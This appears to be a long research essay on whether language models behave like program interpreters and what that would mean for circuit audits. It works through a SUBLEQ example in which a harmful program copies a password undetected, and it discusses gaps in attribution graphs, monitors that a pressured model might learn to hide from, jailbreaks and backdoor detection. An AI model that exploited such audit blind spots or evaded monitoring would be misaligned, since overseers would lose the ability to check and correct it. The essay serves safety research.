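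One cause was the models' own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but they did worse as it contained more errors. A conventional interpreter would carry a wrong total forward but would still add the next number correctly. These models seem to have treated the earlier errors as examples of how to answer, like worked examples in a prompt. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before answering did not have this problem.

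Writing out their working also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could reliably add more than six numbers. The table gives the longest list that each of four reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula in reverse, assuming every step is equally reliable.

| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied steps per error |
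|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | About 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | About 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | About 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | About 540 |

Gemini had the lowest score of these four, although it was the best at following swapped symbols, so applying a new rule and sustaining a long task seem to be partly separate abilities. This task also needs very little interpretation, because the operation is always addition, which a fixed program could do. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also add a list in parallel, so adding 2,176 numbers may not take 2,176 sequential steps.

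### Puzzles with the solution procedure in the prompt

A dispute about puzzles raised the same question in 2025. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple procedure solves it in 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 255 moves for eight. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed on such puzzles above a certain size. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) recount in *LEAD* that giving the models the solution procedure made little difference. This was striking because an interpreter ought to be able to use a written procedure.

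Lawsen replied that the same models could write a program that solves the puzzle. This shows that they knew the procedure, but a model that writes correct code and can't carry it out itself lacks a reliable interpreter. Lawsen and other critics also argued that the models failed because the full list of moves was too long to write in one answer.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the second objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, with only a few moves in each answer. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

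The critics were right about another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Some of the versions Shojaee and colleagues used have no solution, because a boat for three can't get more than five pairs across under the puzzle's rules. Gemini solved versions with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, a much smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions.

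Pushkin and Abbé put the best strategy in the prompt and had models make each move in a separate call, seeing only the current position. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% for any move. Occasional errors like these are easy to correct by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

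The results were different for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models got most moves right almost every time but failed more than half the time on a few. Voting can't correct a move that a model usually gets wrong. The difficult moves varied from model to model, so they are not simply the hardest moves in the puzzle. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces on each side but none with 15, even though the larger puzzle takes 33 more moves.

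Pushkin and Abbé found that a little context often corrected these errors. When a model's votes disagreed, they had it predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before. They discarded any prediction that contradicted the moves already made and took a vote on the next move. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 pieces on each side and 80% of those with 17, while o4-mini's success rate on puzzles with 13 rose from 0% to 76%. The prompt contained the same strategy as before, so the models could apply it to the difficult positions but did so only under some conditions.

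### No interpreter, or an unreliable one?

These failures have two main explanations. A model may have no general interpreter, only a large collection of routines for familiar languages and puzzles. Or it may have an interpreter that makes mistakes and loses out to strong habits. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | No general interpreter | Unreliable interpreter with strong habits |
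|---|---|---|
| A single step under a new rule | Usually wrong | Usually right, unless habit gives another answer |
| New symbols and swapped symbols | Both fail | Swapped symbols fail more often |
| Longer programs | Fail from the first unfamiliar step | Become less reliable with length |
| The same step in a different context | Fails again | Sometimes succeeds |

For the stronger reasoning models, most of the evidence fits the second explanation. GPT-5-mini applied new symbols almost perfectly but had more trouble with swapped ones. After looking ahead, GPT-5.2 could make moves that it got wrong in isolation. Habits tied to particular symbols also resemble the word-specific directions that Thavarasa and Sukumar found inside smaller models. The transformer architecture does not prevent reliable execution, since the MicroPy network ran all its test programs perfectly after being trained to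 execute programs.

The first explanation is harder to rule out for the weaker models, and a version of it remains possible even for the strong ones. A model that translates new symbols into familiar code, but sometimes fails to translate a symbol it recognises, would do better on new symbols than on swapped ones. It would also do worse on longer programs. Only testing with rules that can't be translated into anything familiar would reveal this strategy. It would also help to count how many wrong answers match what the symbols' usual meanings would give, since a model making random mistakes should make other errors too. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for judging what current models can do.

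The evidence for an interpreter is weakest when a model answers without writing anything down. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested four models this way on the short programs, and none scored above 33% with the ordinary rules in the prompt or above 6% with swapped symbols. The successes came from models that wrote out their working. If these models contain an interpreter, part of it is a loop that runs through the text they write, as in Percepta's hand-built machine.

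## What an interpreter would mean for auditing circuits

Safety researchers study circuits partly to predict what a model will do with inputs nobody has tried. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, people need to be able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Circuit audits mostly help with the checks before release.

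An audit starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studies copying. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. Each prompt also has a corrupted version, in which random words replace the repeated five.

The next step is to find the components responsible. An algorithm called ACDC treats the model as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward layers. It goes through the connections one at a time, replacing each connection's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC deletes the connection. In Pythia-1.4b, it keeps about 2.8% of the 80,581 connections.

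The surviving circuit should be able to do the task alone, and the model should fail without it. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the circuits that Makou and colleagues found kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to almost zero.

After finding a circuit, the auditor infers that it will process new inputs the same way it processed the tested ones. If the auditor finds no circuit for a harmful behaviour, they may infer that the model won't show that behaviour.

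### One circuit, two programs

If the model contains an interpreter, both inferences can fail:

1. A circuit audit shows which components produce a behaviour on the tested prompts, and what they do there.
2. An interpreter uses the same components for every program, so the behaviour depends on the program.
3. A later prompt can contain a program that the auditor never tested.
4. A correct account of the circuit therefore doesn't tell the auditor what the model will do when it runs that program.

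The SUBLEQ machine that Giannou and colleagues built by hand is a small example. Its one instruction subtracts the value in the first cell it names from the value in the second, and may then jump to another instruction. Suppose that cell A holds today's sales, cell B holds the total so far, and cell K holds a password stored as a number. Other software publishes whatever is in cell O. Cell O and a spare cell, Z, start at zero.

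```
Harmless               Harmful
1: SUBLEQ A, Z, 2      1: SUBLEQ K, Z, 2
2: SUBLEQ Z, B, 3      2: SUBLEQ Z, O, 3
3: SUBLEQ Z, Z, 4      3: SUBLEQ Z, Z, 4
```

The harmless program is the earlier one for adding A to B. The harmful one adds K to O, which copies the password because O starts at zero. With 3 in A, 4 in B and 9 in K, they run as follows:

| Pass | Harmless program | Harmful program |
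|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z = 0 − 3 = −3 | Z = 0 − 9 = −9 |
| 2 | B = 4 − (−3) = 7 | O = 0 − (−9) = 9 |
| 3 | Z = −3 − (−3) = 0 | Z = −9 − (−9) = 0 |

Both programs use the same heads and layers on every pass to fetch an instruction, read two cells, subtract, write the result and choose the next instruction. An auditor who ran the harmless program and removed components one at a time would find that all of these are necessary, and would get the same list from the harmful program. The programs differ only in their pointers, which are in the input. Decompiling the network would not help either, because it would recover only the interpreter's code.

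A finer description of the circuit would distinguish the two runs. If the auditor recorded which columns each head reads, the harmful run would show a head reading K. But the auditor would have to run the harmful program to see this, and nothing in the harmless run points to it.

For language models, step 2 is the most doubtful. A model may consist mainly of fixed programs, with an interpreter that handles only short procedures. An audit of a fixed program can support predictions far beyond the tested inputs. For example, anyone who understands the trigonometric method in the modular-addition network can predict its answers to all 12,769 sums without running the network. A limited interpreter also limits the harm that a prompt can specify. The filter heads in Llama, for instance, can apply many rules, but only to select items from a list.

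A small interpreter could still be dangerous if its instructions call capable fixed programs. An auditor might find nothing wrong with one program that reads files and another that sends messages, but a prompt could combine them to make the model read a private file and send its contents to a stranger. Auditors therefore need to know how many combinations the interpreter can run, as well as whether a model has one.

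### Different circuits for the same task

An audit can also fail for the opposite reason, when a model uses different components for different versions of one task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) looked for this in Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter Google model. The task was to add two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked every connection in the model by its measured importance.

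Combinations with similar rankings fell into about five families. In one, the numbers had equal lengths, and in another they differed by one digit. Sums with a longer first number formed a separate family from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the numbers also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%, although a + b equals b + a. An auditor who studied only sums with a longer first number would therefore have been wrong to generalise to the rest.

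The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold (a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.6), all 64 combinations belong to one family. The link with accuracy is better evidence than the number of families that the differences matter, because Sun measured accuracy separately.

A June 2026 study by Makou and colleagues is a warning against reading too much into such differences. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits varied with word frequency, and those for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. The models seemed to have separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

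Further tests gave no reliable evidence that connections found only for rare words do something special for them. If they did, they should help little with common words. But when Makou and colleagues added such band-specific connections to the part that all the circuits shared, performance on other frequency bands improved 81–97% as much as on the band the connections came from. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also indicated that the models represent common and rare words interchangeably for this task.

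Much of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Networks have redundant routes and ACDC keeps only some of them, so a small change in the input can change which ones it keeps. Most studies use a more lenient evaluation that can hide this, keeping every connection that leaves a selected component instead of only the selected connections. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

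Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms when they existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy the word that followed this word earlier in the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and give this word's memorised partner". In six of these networks, the two rules depended on different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference.

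That control experiment has two fixed programs, each with its own components, so a circuit audit can tell which one ran. An interpreter would run both programs on the same components, so the audit couldn't distinguish them this way. The 75 circuits show that different lists of connections can carry out the same procedure, though they don't show that Pythia has an interpreter, because every prompt called for the same operation. The SUBLEQ example shows that two procedures can also have identical lists.

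Changes in the form of the prompt may matter more than changes in word frequency. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object identification task. In GPT-2, the circuits grouped by the order of the names, whereas in Pythia they depended on small changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task, the models often used the same components but sent different signals between them. They did not test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on another, as Makou and colleagues did when they found that their circuits were interchangeable.

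### The lookup that attribution graphs left out

The best-known method for tracing circuits in large models comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers. The substitute is made of features, which are units that are rarely active and often correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or the instruction to say a certain word. The team then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

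Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed because the contributions add up only if nothing else changes. They record how much each head read from each position in the original run and treat those proportions as constants. The graph then shows what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it.

This omission is serious if the model contains an interpreter, because looking up an instruction or a variable means choosing where to read. In the SUBLEQ machine, an instruction affects the data only by directing attention to particular cells. A graph drawn with fixed attention would trace the 9 in cell O back to the 9 in cell K and show no contribution from the instruction that caused the copy. The program would be missing from the graph even if the auditor had run the harmful prompt.

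Ameisen and colleagues found milder versions of this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Their graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show that the model chose that word because it had followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

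Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supplied part of the missing explanation. The method splits a head's attention score into terms for pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the position it might attend to. Huang and colleagues did much the same with tokens and positions to decompile small transformers. The largest terms identify the features that made the head attend where it did.

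In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a feature that marks correct answers. The researchers could change the model's choice by weakening this feature on one option and adding it to another.

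Important parts of the explanation are still missing. Positions compete for a head's attention, so an auditor also needs to know why the head did not read from other positions. Kamath and colleagues could find those reasons only by manual inspection. They also could not work out in detail how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the substitute features did not capture enough of that computation.

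Franco and colleagues' method takes the competition into account. It splits the output of earlier components into candidate signals, ranks them by their effect on a head's attention, and removes them in order until the head stops attending to the chosen position. An automated test then checks whether a short description of each signal predicts when it is active. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The drop in Gemma, the largest of the three, is discouraging for the prospect of reading instructions out of a frontier model.

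Other researchers make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits what a head compares into a few readable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that each head reads from fewer positions. In the retrained model, 90% of the measured effects on a set of test tasks could be explained with 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original.

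Some newer tools still don't explain why a model attends where it does. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention patterns as constants because explaining them is a harder problem. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates grouping and describing the neurons in an attribution graph. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that led to harmful medical advice. But it also ignores influence that passes through attention patterns. If a jailbreak worked by making the model look up a different instruction, *ADAG* could show what the lookup retrieved but not what redirected it.

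### How general is a single attention head?

An auditor who finds a head through one task may also misjudge what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. One head that had previously seemed to measure the width of a line of text also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joined the pieces of long words. Even one of these jobs would have been easy to describe imprecisely, because the head responded strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to those from 1987 to 1999.

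The head that selects multiple-choice answers also operated in dialogues and in a sentiment classification task, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied what was stored there. The marks differed from one kind of text to another.

Copying whatever has the right mark is close to what an interpreter's lookup does. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has this single, general function, but they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. An audit based on multiple-choice questions would have found the head but greatly underestimated how many other behaviours depend on it.

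### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of the results that programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs the password. In a language that can express any computation, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

The SUBLEQ machine with unlimited memory illustrates the proof. We can place the three copying instructions, with a fresh spare cell, after any program M that doesn't use K or O. The combined program publishes the password if M finishes and does nothing harmful if M runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether a program publishes the password could therefore also determine whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

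The theorem does not apply directly to a language model, because a model's memory is limited. A model with fixed weights and a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs. If it always picks the most probable next token and uses only the most recent n tokens, it must eventually stop or return to a sequence that was already in its window, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could in principle try every input and follow each run until it stopped or repeated. Choosing tokens at random adds more paths to follow, but the set of possible windows stays the same. Whether the model can ever produce a given output is therefore decidable.

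In practice, nobody could run this check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A context window of 256,000 tokens allows 10^1,280,000 full-length prompts. External storage makes the check even longer. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that a system combining Llama 4 with looping software is universal. Rice's theorem would apply to that system if its storage were unlimited, but any real disk is also finite.

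Even for unbounded programs, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Some programs are easy to check, such as the three-line adding program, which clearly never touches the password. The theorem also covers only what programs do, not how they are written. Giannou and colleagues' version of SUBLEQ keeps instructions separate from data, so a program can't change its own pointers while it runs. A checker could therefore reject any program with an instruction that refers to K, and no program it accepted could reveal anything about the password. It would also reject some harmless programs, such as one that reads K and discards it.

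### Auditing the program as well as the machine

The SUBLEQ example suggests a different kind of audit, in which an engineer verifies once that the machine carries out each instruction correctly, then reviews each program as ordinary code before or while it runs. Turkcan did part of this verification for Loom by exhaustively checking its subtraction layer. The same two steps would suit the processors that people have compiled into pretrained language models.

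Auditors of a natural language model have neither a complete specification of the executor nor an agreed place to read the program. Task vectors come closest to representing the program, but they often form only just before the answer, and a single vector can't carry every task. A person can read instructions in the prompt, but may overlook some in a long document, and the model may not treat them as a person would. Someone monitoring the model would want to know which instructions it had loaded.

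Researchers have built simpler monitors of this sort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes probes that look for malicious intent in a layer's activations and systems that raise an alarm when unexpected features become active. It also notes that there are millions of features to watch, that legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and that a model under pressure from a monitor might learn to hide what the monitor detects. With an interpreter, the order of features would also matter, because the features for reading a file and sending a message could be harmless separately but harmful in sequence.

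Auditors could make progress without fully understanding the executor by focusing on stages that prove general. The truth-value stage that Thavarasa and Sukumar isolated worked much the same way in six languages. Kamath and colleagues found another candidate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some attention heads respond when two pieces of information agree and others when they conflict. These heads helped the model judge both "the color of a banana is yellow" and "18 + 5 = 23". Changing the colour information they compared made the model answer "No" to the true statement about bananas.

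If many behaviours pass through such a stage, one careful check of it would cover part of each behaviour. But the auditor would have to show that the stage is general rather than assume it from two or three tasks. Makou and colleagues' transfer tests are a good model because they evaluate each circuit on every condition, not only the one where it was found. The limits of what a component responds to can be odd, as with the head that stops responding at 1986.

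Developers can also restrict which programs a model can load, for example by accepting requests only from an approved list. Variengien and Winsor did something similar when they patched in a human-checked request. With ten instructions and a limit of six steps, a company could automatically test all million six-step programs, but each additional step multiplies the number by ten. The approach suits narrow products, such as a system that sorts incoming emails, but a general assistant is useful because people can ask it for things nobody put on a list.

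When a model writes out its work on a problem, the text may contain part of the program's execution. Percepta's interpreter writes down every change to its memory, so anyone can replay the run and find the step where it read a password. Most of the language models that followed unfamiliar programming rules also wrote out their steps. Reading that text takes much less effort than tracing circuits, and auditors can do it even for prompts they did not anticipate.

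A language model's written reasoning is less dependable than a machine's trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of how a program ran often contained errors even when its answer was right. If models do more of this work in their activations without writing it down, auditors will depend more on being able to read a program representation there.

### What interpretability has delivered for safety

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding models makes them safer. They conclude that researchers often assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

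Researchers have used a model's activations to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger) that standard tests of its outputs had missed. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream can make a model more honest, less likely to flatter its users, and resistant to certain jailbreaks. PISCES uses interpretable features to find and edit the weights associated with a dangerous subject. It reduced a model's accuracy on the subject almost to chance while preserving its general abilities.

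These methods are often less reliable outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. Steering vectors, for example, tend to work less well on related tasks, and can stop working with no visible sign that they have failed. Simpler approaches are also competitive. Barez and colleagues note that a well-written prompt often controls a model better than changing its activations does. Removing dangerous material from the training data can also be effective. In one experiment, 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data still resisted learning about biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on them.

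Automated auditors are language models that investigate other models. They can use interpretability tools or simply ask questions and study the answers. So far, giving them tools that describe a model's activations in words has produced no clear benefit.

The survey treats false confidence as the most insidious risk. An audit that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception provides little evidence about the other 70%. Attribution graphs also require the auditor to examine a simplified substitute for the model, and a deception circuit might exist only in the original. Even careful explanations of small networks can be incomplete. For networks trained on group operations, researchers proposed one algorithm in 2023 and a different one in 2024, and a third team later showed that both accounts were incomplete.

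Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. They also ask auditors to state what they examined. For instance, auditors should report that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that no such circuit exists. If a model might contain an interpreter, auditors would also have to state which programs it was running when they examined it.
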